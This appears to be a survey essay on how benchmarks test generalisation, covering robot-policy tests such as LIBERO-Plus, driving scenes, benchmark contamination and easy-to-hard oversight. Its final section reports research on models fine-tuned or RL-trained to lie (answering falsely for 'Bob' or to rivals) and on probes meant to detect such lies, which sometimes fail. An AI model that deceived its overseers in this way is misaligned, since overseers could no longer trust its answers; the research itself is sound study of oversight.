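LIBERO (2023) is the most widely used test for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Its 40 simulated test tasks include putting a can of soup in a basket. Many models succeed over 90% of the time, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the test tasks are the training tasks with tiny changes to the objects' starting positions. When they removed the target object, the arm grasped at the air where it usually stood. When they replaced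 the instruction with random letters, the arm still carried out the usual task.

LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the instruction's wording, the task itself or the surroundings. Two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, scored zero when the objects' positions or the task changed. OpenVLA still scored 52% overall because it does well when only the wording or the objects' appearance changes, since the movements it practised still work in those cases.

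*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 altered tasks, generated with seven kinds of change. Difficulty is graded by how many of four models solved each task, and the hardest level contains the tasks that none solved. Like any fitted difficulty scale, these levels are circular, because a task counts as hard when models fail it. The scores for each kind of change are more informative, especially those from before and after extra training on over 20,000 varied demonstrations.

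| Change | Before extra training | After | Did the extra training vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% | yes |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | no |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | yes |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | yes |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | yes |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | yes |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | only by adding objects |

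Performance improved most on the camera-position test, where the training angles differed from the test angles by just 5°, so the test had become nearly in-distribution. The starting pose, which the extra training did not vary, remained by far the weakest point.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark, can be used to check whether this training made the model more robust in general. It tests 17 policies on eight tasks with 42 kinds of change. When the changes were made before the run, the model with the extra training averaged 59.2% and the comparison model without it 59.3%. On the goal-based tasks with a changed camera, both scored zero. The extra training had apparently taught the model to handle little beyond the kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus.

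As *StarVLA-α* (2026) argues, LIBERO-Plus measures transfer only for models trained on standard LIBERO. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) marks results from models trained on LIBERO-Plus data. Models without such training have also improved. The best one in Fei and colleagues' table scored 69.6%, while *CogACT2* (2026) lists a newer model, π0.5, at 84.4%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03%, down from 96.75% on standard LIBERO, and cautions that the gap alone does not show what caused it.

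### Errors in the tests themselves

A software fault can also lower a LIBERO-Plus score. *La-JEPA* (2026) found that the released evaluator corrupts the instructions in 8,493 of the 10,030 tasks by adding the settings used to alter the task, such as "view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". A test of a new camera position was therefore also a test of a garbled instruction. With clean instructions, one policy built on a video generator gained 19.3 points, while policies built on vision-language models changed by at most 1.4, so the fault had made comparisons between these two kinds of policy unfair.

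Higher difficulty settings aren't always harder in practice, either. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) gives each kind of change three levels of severity. For Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7, larger camera shifts reduced success from 63% to 46% and then 29%. But success rose with the severity level for distracting objects, from 72% to 78.5% and then 81.5%.

LIBERO-PRO also has a problem with its instructions, which affects a striking recent result. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, to train a 27-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before each movement. They compared it with published results for π0.5, which had learned by copying demonstrations of every LIBERO task.

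| Test | π0.5 | Tang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Familiar scene, new task | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Familiar task, objects swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |

The 0.75% score is probably too low. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) explains that LIBERO-PRO's usual software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. The robot may therefore receive the old instruction and be marked as failing because it didn't do the new task. The paper cites an independent rerun, reported in an online issue thread, in which π0.5 scored 26% once it received the right instruction. It is unclear which instruction π0.5 received in the published test. The reasoning model's lead is still large compared with 26%, and the file-name problem does not explain its lead when objects swap places.

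Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the task, instead of imitating demonstrations, may explain the difference. Their model's success rate on standard LIBERO fell to 21.9% when it reasoned much less, so it clearly depends on reasoning. But the two models also differ in size and training method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Their study also contains a cut-off split. After training on three groups of LIBERO tasks, the model solved 39.0% of a fourth group, whose tasks take longer to complete, up from 0.4% before any robot training. After further training on two tasks in another simulator, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never used, compared with none for the original model.

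### Moving an object step by step

Singh and Kanjilal instead broadened the training data. They generated 132,610 demonstrations with objects and furniture in new places, and trained a small policy on them. They then tested the policy with the target object moved progressively further along one axis of the table, with 200 runs at each distance, and tested π0.5 in the same way.

| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA, all runs | RageVLA, excluding runs judged impossible |
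|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% | 88% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% | 83% |

The displaced positions are outside π0.5's LIBERO training but mostly inside RageVLA's, so RageVLA can serve as a rough full-range reference model, although it is a different kind of system. Its scores barely fall for displacements up to 28 cm. Those positions therefore don't seem inherently much harder, and most of π0.5's decline looks like a failure to extrapolate.

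At 35 cm, the object was out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. RageVLA's performance appears to drop sharply if those runs are included. But judging from the figures, it succeeded in six of the 100 runs judged impossible, so the cut-off for reach must be slightly too strict. A designer can use a simulator's physics to identify impossible runs, but has to check the rule against actual successes.

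### Changes during a run

A designer can regain some control over the situations a robot faces by changing the scene during a run. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* makes 22 of its changes before the run and 20 during it, triggered by what has happened so far. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded 56.7% of the time when the target location for the object was moved before the run, but 29.2% when it was moved during the run. When the camera was changed instead, the policy succeeded 6.3% of the time if the change came before the run and 60.8% if it came during the run. Perhaps the robot had already done the part of the task that depended most on that camera by the time it changed. The two camera changes may also differ in severity.

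The benchmark also combines changes. Under one pair, five policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9%, though each had scored about 70% or more with either change alone. π0.5 scored 70% and 92.5% on the separate changes, so it would have scored about 65% on the pair if the failures were independent. The paper concludes that policies robust to single changes are not reliably robust to combinations of them.

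That may be right, but the test itself may be flawed. It has eight tasks, and all five scores are close to one in eight, as would happen if every policy solved the same task and failed the other seven. Combining the changes may have made those seven impossible. The human checks covered 335 test cases, one fewer than eight tasks times 42 single changes, so they apparently did not include combinations. Scores for each task, or a trial using a planner with complete information about the scene, could settle whether the test is flawed.

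### Waymo's rare driving scenes

The systems in Waymo's 2025 challenge never drive, so their actions can't affect which situations the test covers. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* describes 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each, selected for events that make up less than 0.003% of daily driving, such as construction zones during a marathon or a pedestrian falling off a scooter. Of these, 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation and about 1,500 for the test. In the test, a system receives 12 seconds of data, including images from eight cameras, and predicts the car's path for the next five seconds.

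Every entrant faces the same situations, which makes comparison fair, but the test doesn't show what a car would have encountered after its own mistake. It also isn't mainly a test of extrapolation, because the training recordings are of rare events too. The dataset makes rare scenes common in training, much as Fremont and colleagues did for partly hidden cars with Scenic.

People rated three possible paths for each scene on a scale from 0 to 10. A prediction within an allowed distance of one of these paths receives that path's rating. Beyond that distance, the score falls tenfold for each additional multiple of the allowed distance, but never below 4. For example, a prediction at 1.5 times the allowed distance from a path rated 8 would get 8 × 0.1^0.5, or about 2.5, which is raised to 4.

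Because of the minimum, a system that missed every rated path would average 4. A system that closely matched a path rated 2 would get 2, less than one that strayed far from every rated path. The ranking averages scores over 11 types of scenario, so it is useful for comparing systems, but the average isn't the share of scenes handled safely.

### Why a graded score is not a failure rate

Safety engineers usually want to know how often a system will fail in use. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) is a set of guidelines written by engineers from the rail, aerospace and car industries. It requires the test data for this purpose to contain each operating condition in the proportion expected in use. Designers can add harder cases, such as badly degraded images, as extra tests of robustness. It also requires the test data to stay secret until the model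 has been fully validated.

They give a formula for the size of the test. If the system fails on a share $\hat p$ of *n* examples, then with confidence 1 − δ its true failure rate is at most

$$\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat p}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}+\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

With no failures and 95% confidence, this is about 6/*n*. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 60,000 runs without a failure. The formula holds only if the examples are independent draws from the conditions of use, and the examples in a graded test are deliberately chosen not to be.

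In principle, we can convert a graded score by weighting each slice by how common it is in use. The restricted vehicle controller A failed in 5% of scenarios with one to three obstacles, 15% with four, 34% with five or six and 50% with seven or eight. A plain average over these slices gives 26%. If the slices made up 98%, 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.1% of actual driving, the failure rate would be

$$0.98\times0.05+0.015\times0.15+0.004\times0.34+0.001\times0.50\approx5.3\%$$

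The hardest slice contributes only 0.05 percentage points, and Waymo's scenes, which have a weight below 0.003%, would contribute even less. But those failures may be the deadliest, so engineers also need to consider how severe each kind of failure is.

The weights are hard to get right. The scenarios within each slice must also resemble those the system meets in use, and some important situations can't be recorded. Uřičář, Hurych and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Designing Datasets and Validation for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a toddler sitting behind a parking car, which is illegal to stage in most countries. They also warn against the common practice of finding difficult cases in the test set and adding similar ones to the training data, because the test is then no longer independent.

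Even perfect traffic records would only give the weights for the drivers who produced them. A controller that drives more slowly than those drivers may have more vehicles around it and meet seven or eight obstacles far more often than they did. Engineers therefore have to measure the weights again with the controller driving, first in simulation or under supervision, and repeat this whenever its behaviour changes.

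## Testing models whose training data is unknown

The designer of the vehicle dataset knows which scenarios were left out of training. Usually nobody knows this about a model trained on much of the web, and fine-tuning the model on easy questions controls only the last stage of its training.

When a large language model's training data is unknown, nobody knows whether it is a restricted model or a full-range reference model, which undermines the comparison between the two. In Armstrong's example of wolves and huskies, the classifier that has seen wolves only on snow is a restricted model, while the large image model is closer to a reference model. If both pass the test, only the classifier has extrapolated. For the same reason, Armstrong expects a large model to pass a second test, in which every training picture of a tank shows a cloudy day. He concludes that testers need a good benchmark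 and also have to control what information the system can use.

### How much of a test is already in the training data

The simplest kind of contamination is a test question that appears word for word in the training data. Developers look for long runs of shared text and delete the matches. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for a less obvious kind, which they call semantic duplicates. These are training items that look different from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. For example, one test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a differently written program that does the same thing.

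Researchers searched 1% of the pre-training data and all the data from later training stages of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. A program found the training passages most similar to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the Codeforces problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

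Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. This complicates graded-difficulty tests, because a drop in scores from easy to hard problems may partly reflect that the training data covered hard problems less.

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on worked solutions to half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems about long stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 87%, about the same as on the half used in training. Rewritten versions of the problems worked as well as exact copies. On True Detective, a related test, accuracy stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on new items from the same benchmark but not on similar benchmarks. The evidence that it doesn't improve on similar benchmarks is weak, since guessing would score close to 28%. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of MBPP also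 raised the score on another programming test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, so the gains are not always shallow.

A more realistic experiment used 10,000 training examples, 500 of which were rewritten MuSR problems. Three models each scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than copies trained without those problems. Each duplicated item appeared at about the rate the researchers had estimated for MBPP. But they duplicated 125 items at once, so 5% of the training examples imitated a single benchmark, which is a high share. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison copy got worse during training.

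These results show a limit of control slices. Fresh items from the same source show whether a model memorised the old ones, but semantic duplicates raise scores on the fresh items too. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting the model's score on a second benchmark from the same field, on which it already scores well above chance. If the score rises only on the first benchmark, the improvement is probably shallow.

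### Training small models on controlled data

The surest way to know what a model was trained on is to train it from scratch on data the researchers generated, as Zhang and colleagues did with their arithmetic stories. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, did this with strings of letters. One operation, F1, replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and another, F2, moves the first letter of the string to the end. The model has to apply two operations in turn and write down the string it gets after the first, an intermediate step called a chain of thought.

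They tested models on combinations of operations that had been left out of training. Some models were trained from scratch, and two were existing models fine-tuned on the same task. An answer counted as correct only if the intermediate steps and the final string were both right.

| Test | Trained from scratch | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
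| New pair of familiar operations | 0.01% | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One familiar and one unfamiliar operation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only an unfamiliar operation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row is a hole like the one in Abbe and colleagues' experiments, since training included three of the four possible pairs. In a typical error, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was given HUSP and told to apply F1 twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU. The correct answer was HUSP, because two shifts of 13 places return every letter to itself.

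Another split shows why the intermediate steps have to be scored. Models trained on F1 followed by F2 and tested on F2 followed by F1 always gave the right final answer, but their intermediate string was always wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the models could keep applying them in the order they were trained on. Scoring only the final answers would have made this look like perfect generalisation. When Zhao and colleagues added an operation for which the order matters, the models scored 0% on the reversed order.

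For the length split, models trained on four-letter strings were tested on strings of two to six letters. Accuracy was 100% at four letters and 0% at every other length. Given five letters, one model answered with four. This is a harsh test because nothing in the training data showed that length could vary. Performance on new lengths improved when training grouped strings in a way that exposed the model to several lengths. Bansal and colleagues' networks trained only on 32-bit strings and still solved 512-bit ones, so not all learned systems fail this way.

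The format split inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the question. When 5% of the question was altered, Llama's accuracy fell to 32% and Qwen's to 10%. Some of these changes also altered the task. In one published example, deleting a symbol turned a two-step problem into a one-step problem, so the test measured a change in length as well as format.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem. If the loss is never negative and never exceeds *B*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

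$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here R is the average loss, *n* is the number of training examples, and Δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no scenario in common. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the loss, so it cannot show that a model must fail. It is also uninformative once Δ reaches one half, because the right-hand side is then at least *B*, and the loss never exceeds *B*. This includes any test slice made up entirely of scenarios that training excluded, for which Δ is 1.

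In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to represent large reasoning models. He adds that the task is computation with one fixed procedure, whereas reasoning models consider several approaches and often change direction. He also points out that people do worse outside their own field, so a fair study would compare models with people.

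The paper now includes models of up to three billion parameters trained from scratch, as well as the two larger fine-tuned models, and all show the same pattern. This weakens the objection about size but not the objection about the task. The fine-tuned models also had to learn what the symbols F1 and F2 meant from examples. Their failure shows that narrow fine-tuning taught them a narrow habit, and they might have done much better if the researchers had explained the two operations in words. Controlled training can establish whether a particular kind of model, trained on particular data, extrapolates, but it cannot test whether the result also holds for a much larger model.

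### Rewriting familiar questions

Researchers can test a large model directly by writing new questions that match old ones. GSM1k (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, matching its style and intended difficulty. If a model does much worse on the new set, it has probably memorised some of the old one.

Templates make new questions easier to produce. GSM-Symbolic, first released in 2024, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and produced 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. One template is a question about how long someone needs to peel and cook food. A cook who peels 6 shrimps a minute and sautés 30 at a time in 10 minutes needs 15 minutes to peel 90 shrimps and 30 minutes to cook them in three batches, or 45 minutes in total. A model that has learned how to solve this problem should also be able to solve it for 120 onions.

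The original study tested 25 models and reported their lower scores on the variants as a sign of limited reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The test is less precise than its 5,000 variants suggest, because the comparison rests on 100 original questions. At 90% accuracy, the score on those 100 questions has a standard error of up to three percentage points from chance alone.

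The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder. Adjusting for this explained half of the remaining significant cases. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. Still, eight of the 20 models showed a significant drop, and chance would be expected to produce only one, although the models answered the same questions and so are not independent tests. Some models probably did rely on familiar wording or numbers, but the general claim about language models was too strong.

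Random variants may also miss a model's weak points. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searches for the variants of a template that a model finds hardest. It changes one name or number at a time and keeps the changes that push the model's internal activity furthest from its usual pattern for correct answers. This produced performance drops up to five times as large as random sampling did. The logic of each problem stays the same, so these failures are real weaknesses. But because the search picks variants that are hard for that model, the size of the drop measures the model's worst case and isn't evidence of contamination.

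*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) extends the templates to several languages, and *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) generates questions on demand with a program called Reasoning Gym. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), three small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between about 53% and 80% on the variants, depending on the model and how it was trained, and all still did worse than on the original GSM8K questions. The models in Mondorf and colleagues' study are from the older Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families. None of these results shows how much the strongest models of late 2026 depend on familiar questions.

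A high score on such variants would show that a model can handle new names and numbers, but not that it can extrapolate, since every variant has the same solution steps as a published question. Once a template is public, developers can also generate training questions from it.

### Using questions newer than the model

Questions written after a model's training ended cannot be in its training data. They must be newer than every stage of training, and the model must not be able to look up the answers during the test. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that their owners keep refreshing, or that draw questions at random from a growing pool.

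New questions may also be harder than old ones, so this test needs a comparison with a model trained before either set appeared. Suppose a model scores 80% on a contest held before its training ended and 60% on one held afterwards. An older model, whose training ended before both contests, scores 50% and 45%. The newer contest therefore seems about five points harder, and the other 15 points of the first model's drop may come from exposure to the earlier contest. However, contests are small. A score of 60% on the 30 questions of AIME has a standard error of nine points, so researchers would have to combine many contests to detect a 15-point gap.

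A new question can also require a familiar method. If a 2026 contest problem needs the same algorithm as one from 2019, a model may have been trained on hundreds of examples of that algorithm. The problem's date rules out recall of the answer but does not make the problem out-of-distribution.

### Generating problems of any difficulty

A generator can make problems that a model has almost certainly never seen. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ways to choose two 20-digit numbers to multiply, so no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. But many textbooks explain the method of long multiplication. A correct answer shows that the model carried out the method rather than recalling the result. Whether it also extrapolated depends on how many long multiplications it was trained on, which outsiders don't know.

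The generator's main advantage is that researchers can keep raising the difficulty. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues did this with puzzles and found that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed beyond a certain complexity. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan reply that the test setup, including limits on output and tools, could explain the collapse.

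The Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, shows why the cause of a collapse in scores is hard to identify. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the 15-disk puzzle practically never, so its scores would collapse even though its error rate per move stayed the same. Researchers can check whether this is the cause by scoring individual moves, or by letting the model write a program that prints them.

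### Two readings of recent progress

Scores may be rising because developers have widened training to cover whatever the benchmarks test. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a sensible goal, since a system trained on every common task could be very useful even if it generalised only shallowly. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues say they cannot tell whether larger models' higher scores on ARC-AGI reflect better reasoning or contamination and tuning to the benchmark. They also took the fall in scores from version 1 to version 2 as a sign of fundamental limits, but that was in February, before the winner of the 2026 contest solved most of version 2. The limits were evidently not fundamental, though models may have overcome them through wider training.

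The other explanation is that models can now go well beyond their data, and the best evidence for it comes from mathematics. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November. VP ≠ VNP means that no formula-like procedure of polynomial size, built from additions and multiplications, can compute a quantity called the permanent of a grid of numbers. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s without success, so no model could have recalled a proof. A computer has checked versions of both proofs line by line.

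Most experts already believed that theorem, so a model could have guessed the conclusion, though not the proof. The exponent of matrix multiplication is a better test of independence from the data. It measures how fast the work of multiplying two square grids of numbers grows with their size. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) describes colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. OpenAI's system proved that it is exactly 9/4, so a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have been wrong.

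A new result can still use old methods. According to Aaronson, both proofs of VP ≠ VNP seem to use a highly nontrivial form of compression and then finish with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". In *OMEGA*'s terms, that looks at least partly compositional, because it combines familiar techniques in a new way. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, seems to go further. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). That comes closer to transformative generalisation, which needs a new approach.

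It can also be hard to show that an answer was absent from the training data. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports an AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17.4 million lines of checkable code. A reader's comment under the post links to an announcement that a human may have found a much shorter proof several months earlier. Researchers would need to know whether any of that work was public before the model's training ended. VP ≠ VNP is a cleaner example.

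These proofs refute the strong form of the first explanation, that models succeed only where training contained the answer or a close copy. They are weaker evidence about how reliably models extrapolate, because companies publish the problems their systems solved, while a graded test also counts the failures. A proof checker also makes rare successes useful. If a system finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, 20,000 attempts give it an 86% chance of finding at least one, which the checker can then identify. A self-driving car can't discard failed attempts this way, so it has to handle a junction correctly the first time.

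Both explanations can be true of the same model, since wider training may supply the parts it recombines. To separate them, researchers could freeze several models, invent a new family of tasks and test the models before any developer can train on it. If the frozen models do well, training on that family cannot be the reason. If they fail and later models succeed, either explanation remains possible. ARC-AGI-3 came close to this design, but by the time a model scored well, the public games had been available to developers for half a year and the harness had also improved. Retesting the models from the launch with the new harness would show how much of their early failure was due to the old one.

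## Testing whether oversight and values carry over to harder cases

In every test so far, someone could check the answers to the hardest problems. People who oversee advanced AI systems may not be able to. They can tell whether a short program works, but perhaps not whether a million lines of AI-written code hide a flaw. Developers can reliably label only the easier cases, and have to hope that what a system learns from them carries over to the harder ones.

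Researchers can't directly measure whether oversight and values carry over to cases that people can't label, because they would have no answers to score against. As a stand-in, they train a system on easy cases and test it on harder ones whose labels are known but used only for scoring. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) compare this with testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*.

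### Reward models trained on easy mathematics

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues used MATH, a dataset of competition problems graded into five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models, which score other models' solutions, on levels 1 to 3 only. Judging a solution is often easier than producing one, so a reward model might handle harder problems better than a solver trained on the same levels.

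They used the scores in two ways. The first was weighted voting, in which a model writes many solutions to a problem and each solution's answer is weighted by its score from the reward model. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model answered 52.5% of 500 test problems correctly. Models of that size trained on the same easy levels reached at most 46.0% with a plain majority vote over 256 solutions. Weighting helped most on levels 4 and 5.

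The other use was reinforcement learning, where a 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0%. The best earlier RL model, which had trained on all levels, reached 33.0%. The new model's lead is small, and its results are less impressive when broken down by level.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
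| The same, then RL on all levels (PPO method) | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| The same, then RL on all levels (DPO method) | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |
| Fine-tuning on levels 1–5 | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

Nearly all of the gain was on easy problems. On levels 4 and 5, the better RL method added about three correct answers out of roughly 260, and the other method lost about 11. Sun and colleagues also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on problems from all five levels. This gave answers to hard problems some influence on the result, and such answers wouldn't be available for problems that people can't check.

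The voting results are better evidence, and programming tests gave a similar result. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with one attempt per problem. It solved 10.7% when a reward model trained on the same introductory problems picked the best of 16 attempts. A model fine-tuned on all difficulty levels solved 5.0% with a single attempt.

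### Following instructions or resembling normal text

Clymer and colleagues built 69 pairs of training and test sets. In each, a reward model is given an instruction and two responses and must pick the one that better follows the instruction, so random guessing scores 50%. LLaMA-30B did well on many shifts between training and test data that look extreme. After training on Python problems, it scored 84% on US history, and after training on easy Raven's puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones.

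Other pairs tested whether reward models favour a response that looks like something a sensible person would write over one that follows the instruction. In ordinary training data, the same response usually does both, but these pairs separate the two. One instruction asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and mentions that a response in capitals would earn $100. On questions of this kind, the reward models often gave a higher score to the response that broke the instruction. They also gave higher scores to accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

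Across all the shifts, LLaMA-30B picked the right response 66% of the time. It agreed more often, 70% of the time, with a crude baseline that picks whichever response the original language model assigns a higher probability. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but not on the ones that tested for specific mistakes.

Clymer and colleagues collected 15 difficult shifts into a benchmark, and the best of seven training methods scored near or below chance on six of them. They chose the shifts partly because standard fine-tuning failed on them, so six in 15 isn't a typical failure rate. The benchmark is more useful for comparing methods. Standard fine-tuning had the highest accuracy on data like its training data, at 94%, but a method with 86% did better after the shift. Developers who chose a method by its accuracy on an ordinary held-out test would have picked standard fine-tuning,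 even though it generalized worse.

### Probes that look for the truth inside a model

When a model's answers can't be trusted, the correct answers may still be recoverable from its internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that takes this activity as input. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes trained on easy questions that a model answers honestly also work on hard questions that it answers dishonestly.

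"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it named Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. The paper used 12 datasets, each with its own measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number being added. It trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

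Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on Bob's wrong labels averaged 0.53, and probes trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions reached 0.79. It recovered about three-quarters of the gap:

$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}\approx 0.76$$

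When the name changed but the difficulty did not, the best method recovered 89%, so harder questions cost something but not much.

On Alice's questions, the truth and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. Most probes in the middle layers tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on familiar data, a method that needs no labels for the hard questions.

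*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can fail without such precautions. In its game, the prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the answer the game calls for is always the truth. RL taught one model to lie to every rival. In that model's final layer, probes trained only on ally cases had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival cases, while probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000.

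A score of 0.006 is far below guessing, but reversing the probe's scores would give 0.994, so the low score doesn't mean that the model no longer represented the truth. We would expect this result if the probe tracked the answer required by the game, which is always the opposite of the truth when playing with a rival. Training on both kinds of case also used about twice as many examples and included truthful labels for the rival cases. Real overseers might not have those labels.

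Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. With another model, two probes scored perfectly on new ally cases but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival cases. The game is very simple, and the probes may be detecting a stored copy of the secret, since the prompt states it.

More natural data show a similar gap. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly when a model lied to please the user or because the prompt told it to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them.

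Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests left out too many complications. They tested probes trained on the easy task of comparing numbers, and methods that use no labels. On one of the harder tasks, judging solutions to school mathematics problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Extra punctuation usually lowered scores by less than five points. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method tracked the statements' political leaning instead.

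Easy labels did have one clear advantage when the unlabelled data was imbalanced. Methods that learned from unlabelled computer commands did poorly at detecting malicious ones when at least 99% of the commands were safe. The probe trained on easy number comparisons did not learn from those commands, so the imbalance could not affect it. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

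### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to values. Suppose someone always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and those doctors all happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that this person values explanations, or that they prefer family medicine. Both conclusions fit the choices so far, but they lead to different recommendations when a specialist explains things well.

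The benchmark contains such coincidences by design. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples of one user choosing between two AI assistants. The preferred assistant always combines one value with one surface feature, and the test then swaps the features.

| Stage | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, formal language (always chosen) | Promotes justice, informal language (never chosen) |
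| Test | Avoids harm, informal language | Promotes justice, formal language |

The model follows the value if it predicts that the user will choose the harm-avoiding assistant, and the surface feature if it predicts the formal one. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing gives 0.50.

The researchers used 11 values, such as fairness, tradition and keeping promises, and 20 pairs of surface features that people had rated as shallow. They placed the choices in eight settings, including healthcare and finance, and asked each model about 12,000 questions. They also tried asking the models to reason step by step and telling them to generalise from the deeper value.

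| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Basic prompt | Told to use the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
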